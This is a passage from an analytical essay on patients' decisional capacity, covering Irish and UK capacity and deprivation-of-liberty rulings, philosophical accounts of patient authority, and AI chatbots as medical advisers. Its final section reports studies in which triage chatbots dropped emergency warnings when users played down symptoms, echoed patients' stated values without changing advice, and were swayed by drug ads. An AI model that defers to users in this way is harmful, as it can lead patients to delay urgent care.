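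The Irish test is close to the English one. Irish Legal News' *High Court* describes a man who resisted assessment. One doctor thought that he could understand and retain information and communicate a choice, but could not use or weigh the information. The judge started from the Act's presumption that the man had capacity.

*Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) summarises the court's first case on the Act, which concerned a young woman the court called Ava. A judge had discharged Ava from wardship and appointed a representative for her from an official panel. Her half-sister, who wanted to make the decisions about Ava's personal welfare, appealed. She argued that Ava had no independent lawyer. The solicitor in the case had taken instructions only from Ava's "committee", the official who acted for her while she was a ward, although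 some evidence suggested that Ava wanted something different. The half-sister also argued that the judge had not distinguished enough between kinds of decision, either when reviewing Ava's capacity or when setting the representative's powers.

Justice Hyland held that Ava did not need a separate lawyer and, as a ward, could not instruct one. But the official had to find out Ava's will and preferences, as far as possible, and present them to the court. The Act requires judges to give effect to a person's past and present wishes "so far as practicable", interfere in the person's life as little as they can, and consider the value of preserving family relationships.

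This gives Ava's wishes more weight than wardship did, but much less than the UN committee wants. It is also weakest when she disagrees with the official, which is when she needs it most, because she has to rely on that official to tell the judge.

### Contentment as consent

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that people who lack capacity can sometimes consent to being confined. The ruling concerns where people live and how closely others control them, and it stems from the case of HL, a 49-year-old autistic man who could not speak. As Wells recounts, HL grew distressed at his day centre in 1997 and ended up in Bournewood Hospital. Because he did not resist, doctors admitted him without using their powers of compulsory detention. They kept him sedated, and staff, fearing he would want to go home with his carers, asked them not to visit.

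The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was not detention. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights disagreed and found a breach of Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to deprive people of their liberty only through a lawful procedure and entitles them to challenge it in court. Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. Independent professionals must now check that a person lacks the capacity to decide where to live, and that confinement is in her best interests, before a hospital or care home may confine her.

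In *Cheshire West* (2014), the Supreme Court had to decide who counted as confined. MIG, a teenager with a learning disability, lived with a foster mother she called "Mummy". She had never tried to leave, but her foster mother would have stopped her if she had. MIG's sister MEG lived in a small residential home and took tranquillisers. P, a 38-year-old man with Down's syndrome and cerebral palsy, lived in a staffed bungalow. His carers sometimes restrained him and put their fingers in his mouth to stop him eating his continence pads.

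The justices held unanimously that P had been deprived of his liberty, and by four to three that the sisters had been too. Under the majority's "acid test", a person was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, whether or not she was happy. "A gilded cage is still a cage," Lady Hale wrote. Everyone in the case assumed, without argument, that people who lacked capacity could not validly consent to their confinement.

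Requests for authorisation in England rose from 13,700 in the year before the ruling to 332,455 in 2023/24, with a backlog of 123,790. The Law Commission estimated that full compliance would cost £2.2 billion a year. Northern Ireland's health minister then proposed a new code of practice, under which people without capacity could consent to confinement by showing that they were happy with it. The region's Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether the code would breach Article 5.

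In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), Sales and Simler wrote for all seven justices of the UK Supreme Court, who approved the code and overruled *Cheshire West*. Courts must now look at a person's whole situation, including the type, length, effects and purpose of the restrictions and how normal the home is. The justices also held that valid consent under Article 5 differs from capacity under domestic law. According to the court's press summary, a person needs "a basic level of awareness" of her living arrangements, enough to know and communicate whether she is happy with them.

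The justices relied partly on earlier European cases. In *HM v Switzerland*, an elderly woman at first objected to entering a nursing home but agreed to stay after the authorities placed her there, and the European court found no deprivation of liberty. In *Stanev v Bulgaria*, a man who lacked legal capacity made clear that he wanted to leave his care home, and the court found that he had been deprived of his liberty. Sales and Simler concluded that what matters is whether the person accepts the situation, provided she has a basic understanding of it.

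They also appealed to respect, because someone who cannot weigh up care plans may still know whether she likes where she lives, and they saw no good reason to discount her view. Under *Cheshire West*, professionals repeatedly assessed contented people to decide whether their own homes were right for them, which could be intrusive and upsetting. Lady Hale had thought such people needed regular independent checks. Sales and Simler replied that other human rights, including the right to private life, could protect them with less intrusion.

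Under the ruling, nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt about what a person feels. Under the draft code, carers must have evidence of "a positive attitude", not just a lack of objection, and must record their reasons and review them at least once a year. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, add that the court treated sedatives as relevant if they could suppress objections.

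Wells thinks the court confused a feeling with an act. A patient who consents to surgery makes lawful something that would otherwise be an assault, and she needs capacity to do that, whereas being content doesn't make anything lawful. Contentment may also have nothing to do with the confinement, since a woman can love the garden and her favourite carer without knowing that the front door is locked. In an earlier English case, a judge required much more than a basic awareness of one's surroundings before a hospital patient could consent to confinement. She would have to understand matters including supervision, possible restraint and medication, searches, and the fact that the police might bring her back if she left.

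He also complains of unequal treatment. The European court has held that even capable adults who hand themselves in to be detained can keep the protection of Article 5, yet a disabled person can now lose it because the people who confine her judge that she seems happy. Carers can misjudge this badly. Mencap, a learning disability charity, described a man whose care provider thought he was content while he was regularly breaking objects and hitting his head on hard surfaces. The safeguards gave his family a hearing, and the family turned out to be right. After the ruling, Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society said in a statement reported by New Law Journal that removing safeguards "makes it easier for abuse and neglect to go unnoticed behind closed doors".

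The court responds to such cases by ruling out consent where there is serious doubt. But carers who have misread a man's distress may feel no doubt, and the draft code does not require anyone independent to check. According to Wells, the justices also decided that MIG and MEG had never been deprived of their liberty, but declined to say whether P had. P's case would have been a much better test of their idea of consent, because his carers sometimes restrained him by force.

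Wells has the better argument about consent. The ruling gives legal effect to a person's contentment, but it does not give her authority over where she lives. Officials can still authorise the arrangement if she objects, and if she is happy, it continues with fewer checks.

The practical arguments are more evenly balanced. In 2015–16 English councils completed only 43% of the assessments requested, so many people entitled to a check under *Cheshire West* got it late or never. Wells would keep the safeguards for everyone but give settled, contented residents lighter and less frequent reviews. That seems better than either ruling, since an occasional independent visit might have caught the mistake in Mencap's example. But the justices could not have designed such a scheme, and a simplified procedure that Parliament passed in 2019 is still not in force.

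### Why an objection may need less ability

On a risk-based sliding scale, a patient usually needs more ability to refuse a beneficial treatment than to accept it. Wells reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Wells thinks an objection has force even if the person lacks the capacity to consent, because consent gives a surgeon permission he did not have before, while a refusal leaves his permissions unchanged. The table shows what a person's agreement or objection can do on each view.

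| View | Agreement | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based sliding scale | Needs modest ability if the treatment is safe | Needs more ability if refusing is dangerous |
| Navin and colleagues | Not covered by their proposal | An overriding burden or goal can be enough |
| English law, for a patient without capacity | Supports treatment but is not consent | Counts against treatment, sometimes decisively |
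| Supreme Court in 2026, on confinement | Can be valid consent, with basic awareness | Usually means that officials must authorise the confinement |
| Wells | Evidence of well-being, but not consent | Has force whatever the person's capacity |

Wells's argument explains why a patient's objection should carry weight, but it doesn't show that the objection should decide the outcome. A surgeon who lacks the patient's permission may still get permission from a judge. BV's surgeon got it, but Mr B's surgeon did not.

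A patient's objection also changes what treatment involves. BV faced one operation that would probably cure him. Mrs P would have had to be sedated and restrained for repeated dialysis, with no prospect of recovering from her dementia. Even if she understood almost nothing about her kidneys, she would have felt the restraint each time. Her doctors could count that as a reason against dialysis without finding that she had any kind of capacity.

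## Why may a person without expertise overrule an expert?

Plato argued that sick people should go to a doctor, and that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern. Most of his modern readers reject both ideas. On government, defenders of democracy can cite the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. The theorem doesn't help a patient, who decides alone. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that she can veto an operation that any number of experts recommend. She needs very little knowledge to do so, so her authority must rest on something other than medical skill. JB, for example, had to have only a broad understanding of her amputation, and many of the German cancer patients did not know whether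 their disease was curable.

### Do patients know best?

The simplest justification is that patients know their own interests better than doctors do, and care about them more. A surgeon can predict how a wound will heal, but her training does very little to help her judge whether a patient would rather die at home than live in a nursing home. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin calls this the evidentiary view in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). Outsiders who think they know better are usually wrong, so people do better under a rule against interference than under one that allows it whenever someone feels sure.

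Dworkin objects that we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them. Many smokers believe smoking is against their interests, would prefer not to smoke, and smoke anyway. Someone might also refuse a treatment he needs because he thinks others need it more. Neither choice is evidence of what would be best for the person making it, yet most of us think we should respect both. Pugh, who would keep the threshold for capacity fixed and investigate risky choices more thoroughly, agrees that the evidentiary view is only partly true.

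A defender could answer that the rule against interfering still works best overall, because officials cannot reliably tell the reluctant smoker from the contented one. Even if that is true, it makes a patient's authority depend on other people's ignorance of her interests. Sometimes her family and friends agree that she should have the treatment, and she agreed too before she changed her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that algorithms or large language models may one day predict very reliably that patients like her will be glad they were treated. If her authority rested only on knowing her own interests best, she would lose it once somebody else could predict them better.

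### A life shaped by one's own values

Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view. A right to autonomy makes each of us responsible for shaping our own life according to our own character and convictions, and includes the freedom to do it badly. The smoker can direct his life by his values, so he may decide how consistently to do it. A low bar for competence makes sense on this view, because most adults can live by their own values even though very few can read a scan.

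Dworkin's view fits less well with how clinicians assess capacity. He wants a general judgment of whether a person can still see her decisions as parts of a life she is directing. On his view, a man with mild dementia has a right to autonomy if his choices are fairly stable and in character, but loses it if his demands systematically contradict one another, however firmly he makes each one. Clinicians assess one decision at a time, which seems right, because the man might have coherent values and still be unable to understand what a new drug would do to him. His choice about the drug would then be very weak evidence of his values.

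Dworkin also concludes that decisions made in advance can be binding. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man later pleads for a transfusion while in his right mind, doctors should give it to him. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, Dworkin thinks that giving him the blood he asks for would violate his autonomy, because he never changed his mind while he was competent.

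He would treat dementia the same way, so a living will could override what the patient wants now. The evidentiary view gives living wills much less support, since people are poor judges of their interests in a condition they have never experienced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on capacity, Agnieszka Jaworska replies that many people with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease still value things, though they can no longer understand or reason well enough to decide about treatment. She would help them pursue what they care about now before turning to an old directive. That seems right for a contented patient who wants to live, because the patient has to bear the result of a choice she no longer remembers making.

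### A claim over the body

Suppose a man refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal doesn't reflect his values, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that under current medical practice, doctors may not restrain him and operate.

John Stuart Mill suggested another reason for leaving a person alone: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Some later philosophers treat the claim over the body as a right that does not depend on how well a person chooses. The encyclopedia compares a doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without permission with one who studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk. Both are looking for cancer and neither interferes with the man's plans, but only the first seriously wrongs him. *Informed Consent* (2008), an article in the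 *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, makes a similar point about a mouth swab taken without consent. Its author thinks autonomy deserves respect only in critical life choices, and whether to have a swab taken is hardly a critical choice. *The foundations of informed consent and bodily self-sovereignty* combines the two ideas, so that consent protects a person's autonomy and freedom from domination as well as her ownership of her body.

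Patients can refuse treatment but cannot insist on it because their claim is over their own bodies. Someone who needs a transplant may have excellent reasons for wanting the next available organ, but she has no right to jump the queue. Skill matters little to this claim because a person's body is hers even if she manages it badly.

By itself, though, the claim that people own their bodies would protect too many refusals. A judge authorised surgeons to remove BV's kidney, though his body was as much his own as anyone's. If ownership were enough for the final say, no court could overrule a refusal, even from a patient who had no idea what he was refusing. The claim explains why doctors need a strong justification for touching someone who objects, whatever her abilities. To explain why only some objections are decisive, we also need the idea that a capable patient is directing her own life.

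### Facts from the doctor, values from the patient

Many doctors and ethicists reconcile expertise with patient authority by having the doctor supply the facts and the patient supply the values. Emanuel and Emanuel call this the informative model in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*. The patient already knows what she values and lacks only information, so the doctor gives her all the relevant facts and then carries out her choice. If the work can be divided this way, a patient needs no medical skill beyond the ability to understand what she is told.

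The difficulty is that someone has to choose which facts to mention. Emanuel and Emanuel imagine a recently divorced 43-year-old woman who has gone back to work to support herself. She has had a breast tumour removed, and the cancer has not spread to her lymph nodes. They write a short speech for each of four kinds of doctor, who tell her different things about chemotherapy.

| Doctor | What the doctor tells her about chemotherapy |
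|---|---|
| Paternalistic, who decides what is best for her | Recent studies suggest a benefit, and a few months of hardship are worth it |
| Informative, who supplies facts | Individual studies suggest no gain in overall survival, but a review of all the studies suggests there is one |
| Interpretive, who helps her work out what she wants | It would add many months of treatment for a small and disputed benefit |
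| Deliberative, who also argues for certain values | The evidence conflicts, so she should join a trial, which would also help future patients |

The informative doctor is supposed to keep values out of what he tells the patient, but he does not mention side effects or how long chemotherapy lasts. Those might be the most important facts for a woman who has just started supporting herself. He also warns her that removing the lump without radiotherapy leaves a 30% to 40% chance that the cancer will return in the breast. He could have said, just as truthfully, that there was a 60% to 70% chance that the cancer would not return there, and she might have felt differently about that option.

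Emanuel and Emanuel admit that the speeches may seem contrived, and a real patient would interrupt. But no doctor can mention everything, and choosing what to leave out requires some idea of what matters to the patient. American law has partly recognised this since the *Canterbury* case of 1972, which shifted the emphasis from what doctors customarily disclose to what a patient needs to know to decide.

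This means a patient can lose control of a decision without anyone overruling her. Clinicians could find that she has capacity and respect her choice, but still have determined the outcome by what they told her. None of this gives doctors a right to make the value judgments.

### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that knowing what should be done does not settle who should have the power to require it. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor commits this fallacy if she concludes that she may insist on a treatment because she knows it is best. Estlund thinks a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. Her expertise gives us a good reason to consent, but it does not replace our consent.

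Estlund's main subject is politics, where most people have never consented to their government. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he accepts that some bosses are legitimate, but he argues that power over others needs a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. A view is qualified unless it is too unreasonable to count, as racist views are. Even if one religion were true and its leaders knew what God wants, they would have no right to rule over reasonable people who doubt it.

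This requirement matters less in hospitals, because most patients who refuse surgery accept that the surgeon is an expert. Mrs Candura did not need to dispute her doctors' credentials to refuse amputation. The simpler part of the argument is enough, since being correct about gangrene does not give a doctor the right to amputate a patient's leg without consent.

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, argues that adults may interfere with young children's choices because the children fall below some threshold of competence and the adults can prevent serious mistakes. He adds that nobody may interfere with a fairly competent person merely because someone else is more competent. Under capacity law, assessors likewise compare a patient with a threshold. If they compared her with her doctor instead, hardly any patient would keep the final say.

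### A right to competent decision-makers

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) starts from the people who are subject to power. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, one that relies on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man because he is a Muslim. None of these verdicts should stand, even if the defendant is guilty. Telling him that the same jurors had decided all their other cases well would not justify the verdict either.

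Brennan infers a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or that are made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. He applies the principle to police officers, judges and politicians, and then, much more controversially, to voters. He would let only competent people vote, perhaps after passing an exam. He thinks this avoids Estlund's fallacy because he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be.

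The main reply, from Estlund, is that reasonable people cannot agree on where competence begins. If a voter exam included basic economics, a voter who thinks one candidate would destroy civil liberties could reasonably consider those questions irrelevant to that election. Examiners therefore cannot choose the questions without making value judgments. The people who pass might also share undetected biases. Brennan accepts that an exam would be unjust for these reasons, but thinks it would be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

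Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, objects that a competent voter must also want to do what is right, which no exam can test because people will lie. Lachlan Umbers, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Objection* (2019), argues that Brennan's objection fails on either of two readings. One of his arguments, as Lai (2019) summarises it in *Response to Umbers*, is that a single incompetent vote imposes a negligible risk on others, smaller than the risk from driving. Lai points out that this argument makes it harder to defend a duty to vote. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, think that electing representatives already gives more competent people more power in a defensible way.

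These replies are persuasive about voting but much weaker as defenses of an incompetent surgeon or judge. One bad decision by either can ruin a life, so the risk is far from negligible. People who disagree about a voting exam also mostly agree that a surgeon should know anatomy.

### Deciding for someone else

Brennan holds that we have a basic right to decide for ourselves but not for others. Estlund, though he defends democracy, agrees that a person's claim to power is much weaker when she exercises it over others. A low bar for competence is therefore easiest to defend when the person deciding also bears the consequences. If Mrs Hale refuses her amputation because she has weighed things badly, she is the one who dies. Her children may suffer too, but their loss does not give them a right to make the decision for her. If her daughter did decide for her and weighed things just as badly,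 Mrs Hale would still be the one who dies.

People who decide for others currently qualify in very different ways.

| Who decides | Who bears most of the consequences | What qualifies the decider now |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The patient | Adulthood and a presumption of capacity, with a test of the four abilities if someone doubts it |
| Surrogate | The patient | The patient's own appointment, a family tie that the law recognises, or a court order |
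| Doctor | The patient | Training and a licence, plus the patient's consent or another legal basis for treatment |
| Judge | The people in the case | Legal training and public office |
| American juror | The defendant | Random selection, with removal for bias or some kinds of incompetence |
| Voter | Everyone the government rules | Citizenship and adulthood, in most elections |

Surrogates can make life-and-death decisions for another person without passing any test of skill. This is easy to defend when the patient chose the surrogate, because the patient gave her that authority. A relative who decides only because she is next in the legal order of priority has a weaker claim. She may know what the patient valued, but she may also be wrong about it, or stand to inherit.

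Requiring surrogates to pass a test of medical knowledge would exclude most relatives and would measure the wrong thing. A greedy son could pass, so Kogelmann's point about voters applies here too. A more useful test is whether the surrogate can understand the decision, knows the patient well and has no serious conflict of interest. Because doctors have to select which facts to present, the surrogate also needs to be willing to ask what they have left out.

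Task skill matters more when the decision is technical. Authority over such a decision requires skill, but skill alone does not give someone that authority. JB could leave her surgeons to decide where to cut, and she was entitled to surgeons who could do that competently. Brennan's principle explains why a surgeon without that skill should not have operated, even with her consent to an amputation, and Estlund's argument explains why a skilled surgeon still needed her consent.

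Capacity assessors also exercise power over others, because they can take away a patient's final say. By Brennan's standard, patients are entitled to assessors who are good at judging capacity. A medical licence is weak evidence of that skill, since even experienced doctors in Marson's study often disagreed about whether patients with mild Alzheimer's disease had capacity.

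## Does a patient who relies on an AI adviser still make the decision?

Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now often determine which facts a patient hears. About 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). In a 2026 survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

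A capable patient who consults a chatbot about her operation still has the legal right to make the final decision. It is less clear that the choice is her own if the chatbot explained the options, compared them and recommended one.

### Leaning on others to decide

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that outside help doesn't make a choice any less one's own. A house buyer who looks at property websites, asks relatives who have bought before and pays for legal advice still makes the decision. Medical consent, by contrast, often rests on a single conversation with a doctor. The paper builds on an earlier model of autonomy by Wilkinson and Levy, in which people depend on "epistemic scaffolding", the advisers and tools that help them understand a choice and apply their values to it. In this model, that support is part of what makes a decision autonomous.

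One proposal for using a language model in consent has four steps. A doctor first talks to the patient about her goals and introduces a clinically validated app. The patient then discusses the treatment with the app at home, for as long as she likes. The app writes a report on her questions and any gaps in her understanding. The doctor reads the report, talks to her about the gaps and confirms her consent.

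A patient might ask the app questions she would think too trivial for a surgeon. The app could also help her work out what she means by "quality of life", or turn a technical explanation into something she can discuss with her family. Allen and colleagues think more patients might refuse treatment through an app, because saying no to it carries less social risk than saying no to a doctor.

Their account is a good reply to the view that an autonomous patient must decide alone. The law on supported decision-making already accepts that a person can decide with help. But unlike scaffolding, which doesn't determine a building's shape, an adviser can influence what the patient decides as well as how well she decides.

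Allen, Levy and Wilkinson acknowledge this and discuss several dangers. One is extra mental work, since the patient has to decide whether and how to use the app as well as whether to have the operation. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that fifteen people who used ordinary chatbots for health information had to think carefully about each word to avoid leaving anything out, which is a lot to ask of someone who is ill.

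Patients might also click through the app without reading it, as they do with a website's terms and conditions. Comprehension questions could slow them down. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) warn in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* that doctors may be careless too, accepting consent obtained by an AI system without checking that it is valid.

The most serious danger is that the choice will not be authentic. Many patients have never had to decide how many months of life they would give up to avoid severe side effects, so they form the preference while they are choosing. If the app's questions imply a particular trade-off, the patient may adopt it and sincerely report it as her own. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes the result as the appearance of a meaningful choice without the agency behind it. Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's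 distinction between opting for a future, which means confronting it and adopting it as one's own, and drifting into it. A patient who accepts each suggestion on a screen may drift into surgery without feeling pressured.

### Understanding the treatment

The case for AI help is strongest for understanding, the first of the four abilities. A language model can explain the same risk repeatedly, in the patient's own language. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, including randomised trials in which patients used ChatGPT or an earlier GPT model before a procedure. The table shows three of them.

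| Procedure | With AI | Usual consent |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary angiography | Significantly better comprehension of the risks | Similar satisfaction |
| Vasectomy | Clinicians rated patients' understanding at 8.8; consultations took 7.7 minutes | 6.7; 10.6 minutes |
| Knee replacement | Anxiety score of 10.5; satisfaction with education 4.2 | 12.8; 3.4 |

Only the angiography result measures what patients understood. In the vasectomy trial, clinicians gave their impression of how well each patient understood. Patients knew whether they had used AI, which may have affected how anxious or satisfied they said they were. Still, these were real patients facing medical procedures, and the results all favour AI.

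In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) conclude more cautiously that the evidence for AI-assisted consent still comes mainly from simulations and analyses of documents. Dababneh's count supports this, since 28 of the 33 studies examined AI-written answers or consent documents and only five examined AI in the consent process itself, one of them in a simulation. Koliou and colleagues overstate the point elsewhere when they say that direct evidence is *limited* to simulations and documents, which leaves out the trials in the table. They report much stronger evidence for older interactive tools, 11 of 13 of which improved comprehension in one review.

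Simpler text can also lose important information. Koliou and colleagues describe a Korean study in which a language model edited consent forms for liver surgery. The model shortened the sentences and improved two measures of readability, but reviewers gave the edited forms lower marks for how they described the risks. A patient could understand everything in an edited form and still learn less about the operation than from the original.

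The patient may also overestimate what she knows. People tend to rate their own understanding of a subject more highly when they believe they can consult experts who understand it. Allen and colleagues cite this as evidence that people naturally share the work of understanding. It is also a reason to doubt a patient's claim that the app made everything clear. An assessor should ask her to explain the treatment in her own words, as with any other patient.

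### Asking a chatbot what is wrong

In those trials, a doctor had already examined the patient and proposed something. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache at home has to describe her symptoms without a doctor's questions to guide her. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

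The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much of that knowledge never reached the participants' answers.

| Stage | Share that named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full written scenario | 91% to 99% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

People without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who were assigned one. All four groups chose what to do about equally well, and most answers were wrong.

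Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. Only about a third of these were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. One person explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

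These people did not lack capacity. The study measured diagnosis and triage, which are task skills, and its participants were only imagining an illness. But it shows a limit to the idea that a patient needs only enough ability to accept or refuse what an expert proposes. When she consults a chatbot first, her decision about whether to see an expert depends partly on how well she describes her symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a related criticism of medical AI tests, which usually start with a ready-made case and so skip the step where the patient describes her symptoms.

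The models in Bean's study date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. The old models could already name a relevant condition when they had the facts, so better medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, but asking better questions might have. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned 802 American adults to a plain chatbot or to a system that used the same language model but followed a structured plan to gather the clinical background, explain what to expect and help the patient list questions for the doctor. Both patients and clinicians who did not know which system they were judging rated the structured one higher.

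That result suggests that the design of the conversation matters as well as the model. The study was about preparing for an appointment, so it doesn't show that people made better decisions. The patients' ratings also did not correlate significantly with the clinicians', so a patient's satisfaction with an AI adviser is a poor guide to how an expert would rate it.

### Appreciation and the agreeable adviser

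Mrs Hale, the invented patient who hoped her gangrenous foot would recover, was weakest in appreciation, the belief that the facts apply to oneself. A careful assessor would test that hope, but a chatbot that tends to agree with its users might encourage it.

*SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model, in more than 5,000 turns of conversation with simulated users. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. But when the user played down the symptoms without adding new medical information, the chatbots often withdrew the warning and ended the conversation. In tests for use in Kenya, they at first kept to their advice in only two of nine such scenarios. After the developers revised the system, the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions did so in all nine.

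So developers can reduce the problem, but patients may not reward them for it. *SIM-UT* cites 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues in which users rated flattering replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy. A frightened patient who wants to hear that a lump is harmless will probably prefer the adviser that says so. Reassurance from family or friends could also pull a model's advice towards less urgent care, according to earlier work cited in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

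Relying on an AI adviser makes appreciation harder to assess. If Mrs Hale says her foot is healing because a chatbot told her so, her belief is false but she has an ordinary reason for it, as she would if a careless doctor had told her. The assessor should correct the information and see whether she changes her mind. If she goes back to the chatbot, tells it the foot is fine and returns with its agreement, she is using it to protect her belief from the evidence. People can use a kind neighbour in the same way, but a chatbot is available at any hour.

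### Whose reasoning is it?

Suppose a patient tells an AI system that she values comfort over a longer life, and the system compares two treatments and recommends the gentler one. She reads the comparison, agrees with it and chooses that treatment. She did not make the comparison herself, but patients seldom do. A cancer specialist may also lay out the options and say which seems to suit the patient best, and we do not usually think the specialist has made the decision.

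Whether a patient who follows an AI adviser still makes the decision depends mainly on whether she could have disagreed. An assessor can ask her what in her own life makes the recommendation right, and what would make it wrong. If she answers that she nursed her husband through chemotherapy and would accept it herself only for a good chance of a cure, the reason is hers, even if the AI system first put it into words. If she would have agreed just as readily with the opposite recommendation, she has not reasoned about the treatments and has at most decided to trust the adviser.

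Her values may also have had less effect on the recommendation than she thinks. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models two patient cases and added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models rated the intensity of the treatment they recommended on a scale from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.

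Two cases are very few, and a small change in the recommendation is sometimes correct, because a patient's values may not affect which treatment is best. Still, a sentence that begins "because you value comfort" is weak evidence that the patient's wish for comfort affected the recommendation. She could test this by telling the system she has changed her mind and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

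Other people's interests can also affect the advice. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports a test of 12 AI models on 33 cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Allen and colleagues point out that even small gifts from industry can likewise affect what doctors prescribe, and that auditors can examine an AI system for bias more easily than they can examine a doctor.

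The best evidence that AI advice changes real care comes from Chen and colleagues' field experiment, which covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large Chinese public hospital. They offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments. When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 87.6% of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without a caution 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of being sued, since recommending a drug is legally riskier than recommending a test.

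Among patients who were offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of them used it. For those who did, the estimated effects were a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. Patients who had been offered the chatbot also said they were less likely to follow their doctor's advice.

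These patients may have been better off, because Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics and the researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term. A patient who asks whether she needs an antibiotic is exercising her authority. But if her wariness of drugs comes from a company's fear of lawsuits, her preference is not based entirely on her own values or the medical evidence, and she probably doesn't know that.

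A difference in choices does not by itself show whether AI supported patients or steered them. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a trial in which 11 of 15 patients who were given a chatbot had genetic testing for hereditary cancer, compared with one of 13 who were not. The chatbot may have removed obstacles for people who would have wanted the test, or it may have made testing feel like the obvious next step. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson suggest checking whether patients' choices match the values they stated earlier, whether the choices stay the same when patients reconsider, and whether patients can make sense of them in their own words. Those checks would be much more informative than the number of tests.

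### How much must she know about the adviser?

Decisional capacity should not require a patient to understand how reliable an AI recommendation is. Judging this takes a good deal of medical knowledge, and *What's the Difference?* (2026) points out that lay users have few independent grounds for checking AI advice. Such a requirement would disqualify most adults. It would also be stricter than the rule for human advisers, since patients do not have to know their surgeon's complication rate before they can consent.

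It is fairer to require a broad understanding of the adviser, like the understanding of the operation that the judge required in JB's case. The patient should know that the adviser is a machine that can be wrong, that the only information it has about her is what she or the hospital has given it, and that she can ask a person to check its advice. She does not need to know how a language model works. If nobody has told her these things, whoever gave her the system is at fault, and her not knowing them doesn't show that she lacks capacity. If the system gives her false information that she has no reason to doubt, her consent may be invalid even though she has capacity.

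Telling patients about AI need not alarm them. In a single-hospital trial by Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (*Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*), patients who had a short, structured conversation about AI-related information before surgery reported feeling less anxious and more in control than patients who had an equally long supportive conversation. The patients knew which conversation they had received, so the real effect is probably smaller.

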